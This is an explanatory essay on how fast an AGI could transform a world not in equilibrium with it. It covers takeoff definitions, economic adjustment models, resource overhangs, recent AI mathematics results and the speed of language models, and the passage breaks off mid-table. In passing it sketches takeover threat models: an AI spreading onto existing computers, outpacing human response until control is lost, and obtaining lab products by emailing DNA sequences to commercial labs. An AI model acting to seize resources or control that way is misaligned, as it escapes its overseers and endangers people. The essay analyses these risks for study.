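# How fast AI could change a world that is not in equilibrium, and how much the speed of its actions matters

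## What is the argument, and what would count as a fast takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from about human level to far beyond it and transforms the world. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the mental work people can. People have argued since at least 2008 about how long a takeoff would last, and their answers range from minutes to centuries. The length matters because it affects how much time people have to react. If the first powerful systems have a design flaw, people would have chances to find it and step in during a takeoff of several years, but might have none if it lasted only several days.

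Much of that debate concerns how quickly an AI could improve itself. There is another route to a fast takeoff, which looks at the world the AGI arrives in and at the pace at which it acts there:

1. The world is not in equilibrium with respect to a new AGI.
2. A system far from equilibrium can reorganise quickly.
3. An AGI acts much faster than people do.
4. So the arrival of an AGI could change the world very fast.

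An equilibrium here is a state in which no agent present can gain much by acting differently, so things change slowly. For example, supermarket shoppers spread themselves over the open tills until nobody would save time by switching. When a cashier opens another till, some shoppers rush to it, and the queues settle again within half a minute. Premise 1 is that an AGI's arrival would create many such opportunities at once, and premise 3 is that the AGI would act faster than everyone else.

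The numbered argument is a reconstruction from different writers who were mostly arguing about something else. The nearest source for the first two premises is Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a running commentary on an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky says there that world output absorbs abrupt shocks and stays smooth overall, but that an AGI that could build machinery at the molecular scale might leave that smooth path "without being pushed back onto it". This is effectively a claim about equilibrium. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also credits him with the point that a fast takeoff is more likely if there are large overhangs, which are stocks of existing resources, such as computers or published knowledge, that a new ability could use at once.

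Premise 3 appears almost word for word in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten: AI works a lot faster than humans, and starting millions of instances costs far less than training millions of employees. The first advantage is serial speed, which is how fast one system gets through steps that must happen in order. The second is parallel copies, which get more work done but don't shorten a chain of dependent steps. A million copies can read a million contracts in an afternoon, but they still have to wait for the other side's reply in a negotiation. Fast thinking does not guarantee the action speed that premise 3 strictly needs, which is the pace of the whole loop of observing, deciding, acting and seeing the result.

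The research organisation Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. It warns that an explosion in AI ability would force the world to handle a string of grand challenges faster than human institutions are built to work. Its argument does not rely on any claim about equilibrium.

Conclusion 4 does not quite follow from the premises. Premise 2 says only that a system far from equilibrium *can* move quickly, and many such systems don't. Diamond, for example, is not the stable form of carbon at everyday pressure, yet it does not visibly turn into graphite. Distance from equilibrium explains why a system might change, but not how fast. The argument relies on premise 3 for the speed, and premise 3 helps only if the AGI itself performs the steps that limit the pace of change. The writer Kevin Kelly disputes this part of the argument, as *Superintelligence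 6* (notes for an online reading group) reports. He thinks faster thought cannot speed up progress very much, because progress will soon be limited by slower processes. Kelly can accept that the world is out of equilibrium and that AGIs think fast, and still reject the conclusion.

### Three things "not in equilibrium" can mean

The phrase covers at least three situations, and they do not support the conclusion equally well.

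One sense is a world with unused opportunities. Some things become worth doing only once somebody is able to do them, such as finding flaws in old software that no one had time to read, running research programmes that no one could staff, or putting idle computers to work. The argument mostly relies on this sense because it gives the newcomer something to gain by acting. The next section uses a simple model to examine how large the gains are and how their size affects the speed of adjustment.

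A world can also lack settled rules among its new agents. Even if every easy gain were already gone, the AGIs, their owners and governments would still not have worked out who may own what, who may copy whom, or which threats to believe. People have had centuries to arrive at property law and borders, and they still fight over both. Forethought mentions agreements to share power after AGI when explaining why humanity cannot leave all of its problems to a well-behaved superintelligence. Missing rules leave the outcome open and may give an advantage to whoever moves first, but they do not make change fast. Border disputes, for example, can stay open for generations.

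The world may also be changing quickly before AGI arrives. Christiano expects very powerful AI to arrive "in a world where crazy stuff is already happening", because weaker systems will have been changing things for years. Such a world is out of equilibrium, but this can count against the argument, since the weaker systems may have already taken the best opportunities. Yudkowsky doubts that people would respond as quickly as Christiano imagines. He cites Covid, when the American drug regulator kept working at its usual slow pace and nobody rushed to build more vaccine factories once the rich countries had most of their doses. If people normally respond this way, the world could be visibly in upheaval while most of the opportunities remain untaken. One pandemic is thin evidence for a general rule, though the stakes in this case were obvious to everyone.

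### How to measure the speed of a takeoff

The oldest measure of takeoff speed is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries, according to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*.

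Other writers draw the lines elsewhere, so two people can agree on every date and still disagree about whether a takeoff was fast. A six-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, would call it soft, the usual word for slow, because he reserves "hard" for minutes, hours or days. It would count as hard in *AI Takeoff*, where the range for a hard takeoff extends to months.

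They can also measure takeoff from different starting points. Tom Davidson, who built one of the more detailed models of takeoff, treats the approach to AGI and the step from AGI to superintelligence separately. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), his best guess is that the second takes less than a year unless humanity chooses to go slower. His probabilities for the approach depend heavily on how much computation it takes to train an AGI. If it takes about 10^31 operations with the algorithms of 2020, which is lower than his own median, he gives about a 40% chance that the approach takes less than one year, 70% that it takes less than three and 90% that it takes less than ten.

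Christiano proposed a test based on economic growth rather than on the AI itself. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first single year in which it doubles, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Output growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while a four-year doubling requires about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in modern economic history. AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to estimates of past gross world product, and found two cases where output doubled in some number of years without ever having doubled in four times as many. The more recent ended about 5,000 years ago, when output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Output probably also met the condition between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though records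 from that period are sparse.

Anyone with the figures can apply the test, but it has an odd property, which *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* shows by dividing the economy into the part that AI drives and everything else. In a made-up example, the AI part begins at one four-hundredth of the rest and quadruples every year, while the rest grows at 3%. World growth in successive years is then about 4%, 6%, 14%, 41% and 111%. Output rises by about 76% over the first four years, which falls short of a doubling, and then more than doubles in the fifth year alone, so the takeoff is fast. If the AI part triples each year instead, output just manages to double over four years before it first doubles in one, so the takeoff is slow. The AI part grows at a steady rate in both cases, but the first takeoff counts as fast because a small thing growing quickly does not show up in a total until it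 is nearly as large as the total.

This is one reason to separate speed from continuity, as CeSIA, a French research centre, does in its AI safety textbook. Continuity is about whether ability rises smoothly and predictably or in unexpected jumps. Progress of either kind can be slow or very fast.

Yudkowsky has a more basic objection to measuring output. He mainly expects growth to stay near 5% a year until everybody dies within seconds, so there would never be a year of 3,000% growth to record. People who share that worry would mark the end of a takeoff at the moment humans lose control. *AI Takeoff* defines it similarly, as ending when the AI is capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. That moment could come well before output accelerates, since an AI (or a group of people using one) needs only to beat its opponents, which may take less time than rebuilding an economy. It could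 also come years after a boom that people managed perfectly well. The drawback of this definition is that no statistic measures the loss of control. Humans might lose control gradually over a decade, and might agree on the date only when it was too late to matter.

### Fast ability, slow world

Bostrom measures takeoff by changes in the AI, whereas Christiano measures it by changes in the world. Loss of control is also a change in the world. Davidson distinguishes "capabilities takeoff", which is how quickly AI improves around the human level, from "impact takeoff", which is how quickly AI's effect on some part of the world grows. I will call these "capability takeoff" and "world takeoff". Davidson points out that deployment decisions and various bottlenecks affect the world takeoff much more than the capability takeoff.

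Vaccine development shows how far a capability takeoff can outpace a world takeoff. Yudkowsky observes that people can already design a vaccine in a day, and that the rest of the wait is bureaucratic. Suppose trials, approval and manufacture take 300 days, and that within one week an AI goes from matching a good vaccine designer to outclassing every living one, cutting the design stage from a day to an hour. Design is now 24 times as fast, but the vaccine reaches patients after 300 days and an hour instead of 301 days, a saving of about 0.3%. In this example, a one-week capability takeoff produces hardly any world takeoff. Yudkowsky, who does not doubt AI's power, instead concludes that the delay will last until some AI can get round the bureaucracy.

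Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, add a middle stage: an ability first exists inside the company that developed it, then goes into widely used products, and only later measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI researchers seem to expect a long lag too. In a 2023 survey, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and for the full automation of labour it was 2116. But the answers depend considerably on how such questions are worded, so the 69-year gap is not a reliable estimate of the lag. Software also spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.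 Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might shorten the stages by helping with its own deployment.

Sarma argued in 2017 that takeoff speed refers to the AI's level of intelligence, not to changes people notice around them. He also suggested, as few others do, that a hard takeoff might disrupt the world less than a soft one, because a more intelligent system would act with better information and more skill. He assumes that the system has the values its designers intended, and without that assumption its greater skill is not reassuring.

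The conclusion of the numbered argument is about the world takeoff. None of its premises mentions AI ability going up.

### A fixed level of ability could be enough

The argument therefore does not depend on self-improvement. If premises 1 and 3 hold, an AGI that stayed at human level would still find a world unadapted to it and act faster than people. Writers who disagree about much else accept that self-improvement is optional. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, but grants that disaster does not require self-improvement, because humans might build dangerous superintelligent systems unaided. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, think the first AGI's mind could be so tangled that it masters nanotechnology before it understands itself, though they still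 give self-improvement a decent chance of mattering early.

*Foom & Doom 1* predicts an extremely sharp takeoff without self-improvement, but for a different reason. It says human researchers would need only 0 to 30 person-years to take a future kind of AI from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent, which is a takeoff in capability. This bears on the numbered argument indirectly. The world would have no time to adjust to an AGI that appeared so suddenly, which makes premise 1 easier to believe.

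The purest version of the fixed-ability case is a thought experiment in an essay by Cunningham (2026), an economist who used to work at OpenAI. He increases the quantity of human-level labour but not its quality. Two common objections therefore don't apply: that humans are already near the limits of intelligence, and that a high IQ does not raise people's earnings much. He assumes that AI and human labour are interchangeable, and says that if some essential step still needs a person, the world has not reached AGI. This definition rules out human bottlenecks, but not other delays, such as the time needed to run clinical trials or let concrete set.

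Without superintelligence, a takeoff would probably take longer. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI workers could set off very large changes "even without superintelligence". These changes might take perhaps five to 20 years, compared with a few months for an explosion in AI ability. That would not be a fast takeoff on Bostrom's scale. It might well count as a slow one by Christiano's test, with world output doubling in four years along the way.

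## Why might the world be out of equilibrium for a new AGI, and why would that make change fast?

A world is in equilibrium when people have moved their money, time and effort to the uses that earn the most. Yudkowsky (2013) explains in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if an extra hour or dollar earns more in one use than in another, a sensible agent moves resources towards the better use. As the best opportunities there run out, the return on that use falls, while the return on the neglected one rises. The agent stops moving resources once the two returns are about equal.

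This balance depends on what the agents can do and what it costs them. Suppose a company has 10,000 old supplier contracts, and one in 50 contains an unnoticed overcharge of $5,000. A lawyer needs an hour to read each contract and charges $200. Reading them all would cost $2 million and recover $1 million, so the company is right to leave them unread. If an AI can read each contract for $1, the company can recover the same $1 million for $10,000, so leaving them unread becomes a mistake even though the contracts haven't changed.

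The gap is the distance between the world's present arrangement and the one it would settle into once people (or AIs) fully used the new ability. The size of the gap that an AGI opens depends on how much use the world has for more thought, so making thought easier to produce does not guarantee a large gap. Yudkowsky gives an example from evolution. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain shrinks and the body saves the energy. If extra thinking brings a large benefit, the brain grows and uses more energy in total, because each unit of energy it uses now does more for the body than before. The brains of human ancestors did grow, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Similarly, cheaper lighting can raise what people spend on lighting, unless their rooms are already as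 bright as they like.

An AGI's effect also depends on what else is scarce. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 45 units for the hot dogs and nine for the buns, or 54 in all. If a machine then makes the buns without effort, 54 units are still not enough for a tenth meal, because ten hot dogs take 55. An AGI that made thinking effortless would have just as little effect where thinking is a small part of the work and another necessary input keeps getting harder to produce.

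### What a newcomer could use at once

An AGI could close some of the gap immediately by using overhangs, and computers are the usual example. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer spreading onto existing machines to waiting for new ones, because chip factories take so long to build that the investment pays back slowly. He wrote this before companies built large data centres for AI. The best chips now mostly run AI already, so few would be idle when a new AGI arrived. Its owner could still install it on those chips in place of weaker models, without waiting for new hardware.

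Published knowledge is a second overhang. No human can read more than a small fraction of the scientific literature, so a result that would solve a problem in another field can go unused for decades. Old data can only yield so much, though. Yudkowsky notes that, in some formal models, a learner who can ask its own questions learns at a fundamentally different rate from one who only sees the answers to other people's. But he also thinks people draw far fewer conclusions than they could from the evidence they already have.

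The third overhang is infrastructure, such as payment systems, delivery networks and firms that take orders from strangers. In one scenario Yudkowsky sketches, an AI needs no laboratory of its own because it can email DNA sequences to commercial ones, some of which return the finished product within 72 hours.

An AGI in the Stone Age would have had almost none of this. Even with a computer to run on, it would have found no written records to learn from, no machines to control and only small bands of people to talk to. It would have had to talk them through mining and smelting before anyone could make a decent tool. Yudkowsky considers a milder version, in which a superintelligence arrives in the thirteenth century knowing no physics or chemistry. He finds it plausible that it would need a while to build advanced tools. He finds such a delay less plausible now that protein synthesis, extremely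 fast cameras and vast stores of data exist.

The gap was surely larger in the Stone Age than it is now, since nearly everything remained to be invented, but people had no quick way to close it. Overhangs therefore matter mostly because they save a new AGI a long period of building.

### Whether the big gains are already in the past

There is a serious argument that the gap is small. The individual human brain may explain only a little of why humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not. Language and large populations may explain most of it, because they let people accumulate knowledge over centuries. If a species can gain only once from starting to accumulate knowledge, an AGI could not repeat that gain. Yudkowsky sets out this argument under the heading of "one-time gains". In his example, a population of 100 million might multiply what it achieves by much more when it goes from sharing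 none of its knowledge to sharing 1% than when it goes from 1% to 99%.

Yudkowsky doubts that all the large thresholds are behind us. The printing press seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing had, although people had been sharing knowledge long before it. Every gain is in a sense one-time, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but new inventions have kept coming. He thinks it unlikely that such a young species has already come 99% of the way. Humans still cannot expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. They also cannot copy a skill from one head to another, which AIs can do. He concedes that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute any of this.

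The argument for a fast takeoff requires only a one-time gain. If an AGI's arrival opened a single large gap, and the world closed it within two years and then returned to its old growth rate, those two years would still have been a fast takeoff.

### How the gap and the speed combine

A simple model shows how the size of the gap and the speed of adjustment work together. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and its units are arbitrary. Suppose the world closes the gap at a rate equal to the remaining gap divided by an adjustment time, T:

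rate of change = gap / T

If the gap is 100 units and T is 10 years, change starts at 10 units a year and slows as the gap shrinks, so the gap shrinks by about 9.5 units in the first year. If T is one year, it shrinks by about 63 units in that time. In general, the part of a starting gap G that has closed after t years is G × (1 − e^(−t/T)), which is about 63% of G when t equals T.

| Starting gap | T | Closed in the first year | Time until 20 units have closed |
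|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 9.5 | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 1 year | 63 | 2.7 months |
| 25 | 10 years | 2.4 | 16 years |
| 25 | 1 year | 16 | 1.6 years |

The last column could stand for how much change laws and institutions can take before they stop working properly. That point comes in less than three months in the second row and after 16 years in the third. Quadrupling the gap and cutting T to a tenth together make the starting rate 40 times as high. This is why premise 1 (the world is out of equilibrium) and premise 3 (AGIs act fast) belong in one argument. People have years to respond to a large gap if the world is slow, and fast agents soon run out of things to change if the gap is small.

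However, in this model it takes about 0.69 × T to close half the gap, whatever the size of the gap. So anyone who measures a takeoff by how long it takes to finish needs only premise 3, not premise 1. The size of the gap does affect how much will have changed by a given date.

Slow adjustment can also create a gap. Suppose ordinary progress moves the best possible arrangement of the world by two units a year, and people adjust with a T of 10 years. The gap settles at 20 units, because at that size people close two units a year, as many as progress adds. Now suppose agents arrive who have no new abilities but adjust with a T of one year. The world changes by about 13 units in their first year instead of two. The rate then falls back towards two units a year as the backlog clears, and the agents would need new abilities to sustain the faster pace.

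### Growth by copying starts slowly

In this model change is fastest on the first day, as if the newcomer were already everywhere that it could be useful. A newcomer that starts small and multiplies follows a different curve. At first there are few copies to make more copies, and at the end little room is left, so growth peaks in the middle. The standard equation for this is

rate of change = r × x × (1 − x/100)

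where x is how much of a 100-unit gap the newcomer has filled and r is its growth rate when nothing holds it back. If it begins at one unit and would double every year without limits (r ≈ 0.69), it has not quite reached two units after a year. It takes 6.6 years to get halfway, and only then does the pace reach its maximum of about 17 units a year. The first molecules that copied themselves must have had a similarly slow start.

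An overhang of existing computers lets a new AGI skip part of the slow early growth. If there are already enough computers for its copies to fill 20 units at once, it reaches the halfway point after two years instead of 6.6. The doubling time matters even more. Software that started from one unit and doubled every month would get halfway in under seven months, though it could keep doubling only while there were machines to run it on. Copies that need new chip factories would multiply only as fast as the factories could be built.

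Christiano says that as long as there is free energy in the environment, a civilisation can grow in proportion to its size without inventing anything, which gives exponential growth. If a larger civilisation also invents faster, its growth rate rises with its size, so it grows faster than exponentially. Both kinds of growth depend on the world being out of equilibrium, meaning that it has a supply nobody has claimed yet.

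### Why distance alone does not bring speed

A wooden house, like a diamond, is far from equilibrium, because wood releases a lot of energy when it combines with oxygen. The house may stand for 300 years, but if somebody drops a match in it, it can burn down in an hour. The available energy is the same in both cases, and the match only starts its release. In the model, the gap stays at 100 while T falls from centuries to an hour.

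The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, shows how one slow step can set the pace of a whole process. In Yudkowsky's account, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. The reaction was this slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late, from the decay of fission products, and it would have died away without them. If the prompt neutrons, which come out immediately, had produced the same growth on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast. Yudkowsky suggests that building new instruments and machines might slow an AI down as the late neutrons slowed the reactor. A sensible agent would work on whichever step was holding it back, but he grants that progress might still not be fast in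 the world it ended up in.

Some barriers stop change completely instead of slowing it. Yudkowsky points out that a mutation with half the benefit takes twice as long to spread through a population and has half the chance of spreading at all. If an adaptation needs a series of mutations and each brings only a thousandth of the usual benefit, the adaptation never evolves, however useful the finished version would have been.

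Human arrangements get stuck in the same way. Swedes used to drive on the left, although neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right. This was an equilibrium only for individual drivers, none of whom could improve matters by switching alone. The government could move all of them at once, and after years of planning it switched the whole country on a single September morning in 1967.

Whether a state counts as an equilibrium depends on which moves the agents can make. Size alone can matter, as Yudkowsky observes: paying $1 million to improve all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. An AGI that could run a million coordinated copies, or stick to a plan that loses money for its first 50 steps, might overcome barriers that have held for centuries. It would do less well against barriers that don't depend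 on the applicant's ability, such as a rule that a human official must sign a form in person.

A natural objection is that the human world looks too ordered and stable for one more participant to upset. Billions of people keep to laws, prices, timetables and technical standards, many of which have survived wars and revolutions.

People built the world's current arrangements for people, and some of them work only because humans are slow, few or easily bored. A short password is safe if an attacker has to type each guess by hand. A public consultation works if a few hundred citizens write in, but not if a million fluent letters arrive overnight. A company can hide an awkward clause on page 90 because nobody will read that far. Such arrangements can be stable among humans and still offer easy gains to an AGI.

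But the reply covers only part of the human order. Much of that order would also constrain an AGI, at least at first, since it would need customers, electricity and permission to use a bank account. Other parts, such as standard shipping containers and online payments, would help an AGI that could use them, because they make the world easier to reorganise. So we can't infer much either way from how ordered the world looks. It would be more useful to check, institution by institution, which ones depend on a human limit that an AGI would not share, but I know of no thorough attempt to do this.

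### Old mathematical problems that fell within weeks

Mathematics and computer science offer a recent example of applying a new ability to a large stock of old problems. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) sorted through them a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. The papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so most did not come from searching for a single exception to a rule. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

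AI settled three famous problems within nine weeks of that release. In late October, it refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time needed to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859 (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). OpenAI then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December (GeekRadar, *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim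 hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?*, 2026). The result is that some spaces have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but differ from the ordinary one in their smooth structure.

The idea of equalised returns fits the October release well. A mathematician who spends five years on a famous problem and fails has lost a good part of a career, so most mathematicians sensibly choose more tractable problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each of OpenAI's results cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. At that price it makes sense to try thousands of problems and accept the failures, so hard problems that people had good reason to avoid are now worth attempting.

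Published knowledge was an overhang here too, since the results these proofs needed were already in journals, where any mathematician could have used them. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that one of the two routes by which OpenAI disproved the conjecture follows a programme that humans had already laid out. That route uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Morrison and two colleagues had defined in earlier papers. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), thinks the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

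Some of these problems also seem to have come within reach of more than one AI at about the same time. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Самойлова (2026) reported in *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени*, an article for the Russian science magazine N + 1. In September, OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger one on the day of the Riemann proof, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Luck at one company is therefore a poor explanation for these results, though rival companies naturally work on the same famous problems.

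The sequence is weak evidence of what an AI of fixed ability would find already within its reach when it arrives, because this AI was improving or getting more help over time. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced a related result along the way. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the problem was then no closer to a solution. Torres says the proof that came three months later took months of repeated work, with an expert guiding the model.

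The October release is better evidence on that point, since it came mostly from one model running a standard procedure. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and roughly nine in ten yielded no result good enough to publish. Those problems may need new ideas, or they may have needed more than three hours. Either way, a newcomer can be far better than people at something and still leave most of the old problems unsolved after its first pass.

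Mathematics can also change faster than almost any other field. In 2013 Yudkowsky singled it out as the field where only the researchers' speed of thought limits progress. He contrasted it with high-energy physics and astronomy, where researchers have to wait for particle accelerators and telescopes. Mathematicians also don't need to recruit patients, build facilities or get permits, and their results don't lose anyone money.

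Even checking a proof can be quick. Alpöge wrote the Riemann proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines and that volunteers certified it the next day. Understanding the proof takes people longer. Written versions came to more than 250,000 pages, and according to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting its ideas to take years.

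So far the effect outside mathematics has been small, at least for the result with the most obvious link to practical computing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's new algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility in turn. The better of its two versions needs an input with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer will ever hold a formula of that size.

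## How much faster than people can AI systems think?

The simplest argument for premise 3, that an AGI acts much faster than people, is a comparison of hardware speeds. A modern chip runs at about 1 GHz, or a billion clock ticks a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about 100 times a second. The chip's rate is about ten million times the neuron's.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has used this number to explain AI risk to newcomers. He says people would look like plants or rocks to digital minds running at ten million times human speed. He then plays a film of people in a railway station, slowed down by what he estimates is about 100 times, in which they barely move. One reader calculated from the frame rates that the film was slowed by closer to 26 times, so a speed difference far smaller than ten million is enough to make people look almost motionless.

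People who compare the speeds of transistors and neurons often also give a lower estimate of AI's advantage. In *Good depictions of speed mismatches between advanced AI*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argues that AI would still be 100 times as fast as people if we were 100,000 times worse than the brain at running its work in parallel. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it takes 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, which leaves the machine 10,000 times as fast. The arithmetic is right in both cases, but the factors of 100,000 and 1,000 are illustrations, not measurements.

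A chip's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks, because producing even one word takes millions of clock ticks. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, estimates how fast a language model runs on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a clock speed of 1.41 GHz. AI models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices. Moving the data and starting the calculation take time, so even the smallest multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and one that makes good use of the chip takes about 100. A typical language model performs about 200 of these in a row for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. That comes to 20 milliseconds a token, or 50 tokens a second. In 20 milliseconds, the chip's clock ticks about 28 million times and a fast neuron fires twice, so the clock is more than ten million times faster than the neuron, but the model produces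 only one token in that time.

This calculation describes how companies run AI now, and a machine built for speed could do better. Its top speed would depend on how many steps must happen in order, because extra hardware can do the rest of the work in parallel. One commenter on the post imagines a machine with a separate multiplier for each of a model's 175 billion connections. By the commenter's estimate, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an Nvidia H100, a newer AI chip, and might run a million times as fast as a brain. Another commenter doubts this, since light could not cross that much silicon in one clock tick. The first replies that engineers could divide the machine among thousands of chips with optical links, but expects that nobody will build it, because companies can earn more from the same silicon when many users share it at a lower speed. The clock ratio may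 therefore give some idea of a distant upper limit, but it is of little use for predicting the speed of an AGI that has to run on the data centres of the next few years.

The post recommends comparing total computation instead. By that measure, an H100 roughly matches one common estimate for the brain, at about 10^15 operations a second. Total computation is a good guide to how much work gets done, but not to how long someone waits for a particular answer. Premise 3 is about waiting, so output speed (tokens per second) and response delay (the time before an answer begins) are better measures for it.

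### What limits the speed of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time. Choosing each token takes a pass through all of the model's layers, and the model normally cannot start on the next token until that pass is finished. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. This often takes longer than the arithmetic, because memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, is limited.

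Larger models therefore tend to write more slowly. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Suppose each parameter takes one byte and a chip can read 8 trillion bytes a second. Reading 49 billion parameters then takes about 6 milliseconds, which limits the model to roughly 160 tokens a second. Engineers can raise the limit by spreading the model over several chips that read at the same time, although the chips then lose time exchanging results. In practice the model writes 78.1 tokens a second.

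Companies also accept slower output to save money. Once a chip has fetched the parameters, it can apply them to 50 users' texts for not much more than the cost of one. Each user waits slightly longer for each token but pays a small fraction of what it would cost to be served alone. A customer who wants the fastest possible service needs the chip to serve fewer users at once, and so has to pay for capacity that others would have shared. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Opus 5, which runs at roughly 2.5 times the standard 52.8 tokens a second.

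Speed can also be gained more cheaply. In speculative decoding, which DeepSeek offers as an option, a small helper predicts the next several tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Another way is to use a smaller model and accept worse answers. On the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the fastest models are Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5, and neither ranks near the top for intelligence.

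The most capable models of late 2026 still write at close to 50 tokens a second, the speed the post calculated for much older chips. Artificial Analysis measured 54 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 69 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Companies have probably used most of the hardware gains to make models better and cheaper rather than faster. Even so, 54 tokens a second is about 40 words a second, and a fast typist manages about one.

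AI does worse on response delay. *Ultra Instinct* (2025), an essay by a robotics developer, puts the delay for a typical large model at about half a second, which lets it react once or twice a second. People react to each other five to ten times a second in conversation, and decide where to put their hands and feet about ten times a second. Models that reason before they answer take far longer. GPT-6 Astra takes 214 seconds to begin its answer at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The lowest setting cuts this to about two and a half seconds, which is still much slower than human reactions.

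### How long a whole task takes

Neither measure shows how much sooner an AI finishes a piece of work. For that we also need to know how much it writes along the way:

speed advantage = human time / (tokens needed / tokens per second + time spent running tools)

Most of these figures come from office work. The tasks in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* require spreadsheets, presentations and memos as part of business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of files. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens a second, which takes a little over 25 minutes. Running tools, such as programs that read the files, added 3.1 minutes, for a total of about 28.5 minutes.

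Artificial Analysis does not say how long these tasks take people, so that number has to be a guess. If a skilled person needs four hours, Fable 5 is about eight times as fast, and if the person needs eight hours, it is about 17 times as fast. A model that wrote the same amount at GPT-6 Astra's 54 tokens a second would take 46 minutes, which is about five times as fast as the person in the four-hour case and ten times as fast in the eight-hour case.

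These multiples are much lower than the 40-fold advantage in raw writing speed because the AI writes far more than a person would. The 139,000 tokens are about 100,000 words, as long as a novel, but the client may receive only a spreadsheet and a two-page memo. The rest is mostly reasoning, code and drafts, and a person does much of that work without writing anything down.

Users can choose how much a model reasons, and the choice has a large effect on its speed. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* page gives these figures for Claude Fable 5.2, averaged over a mixture of tests:

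| Effort setting | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer begins | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.5 | 7 | $3.10 | 54 |
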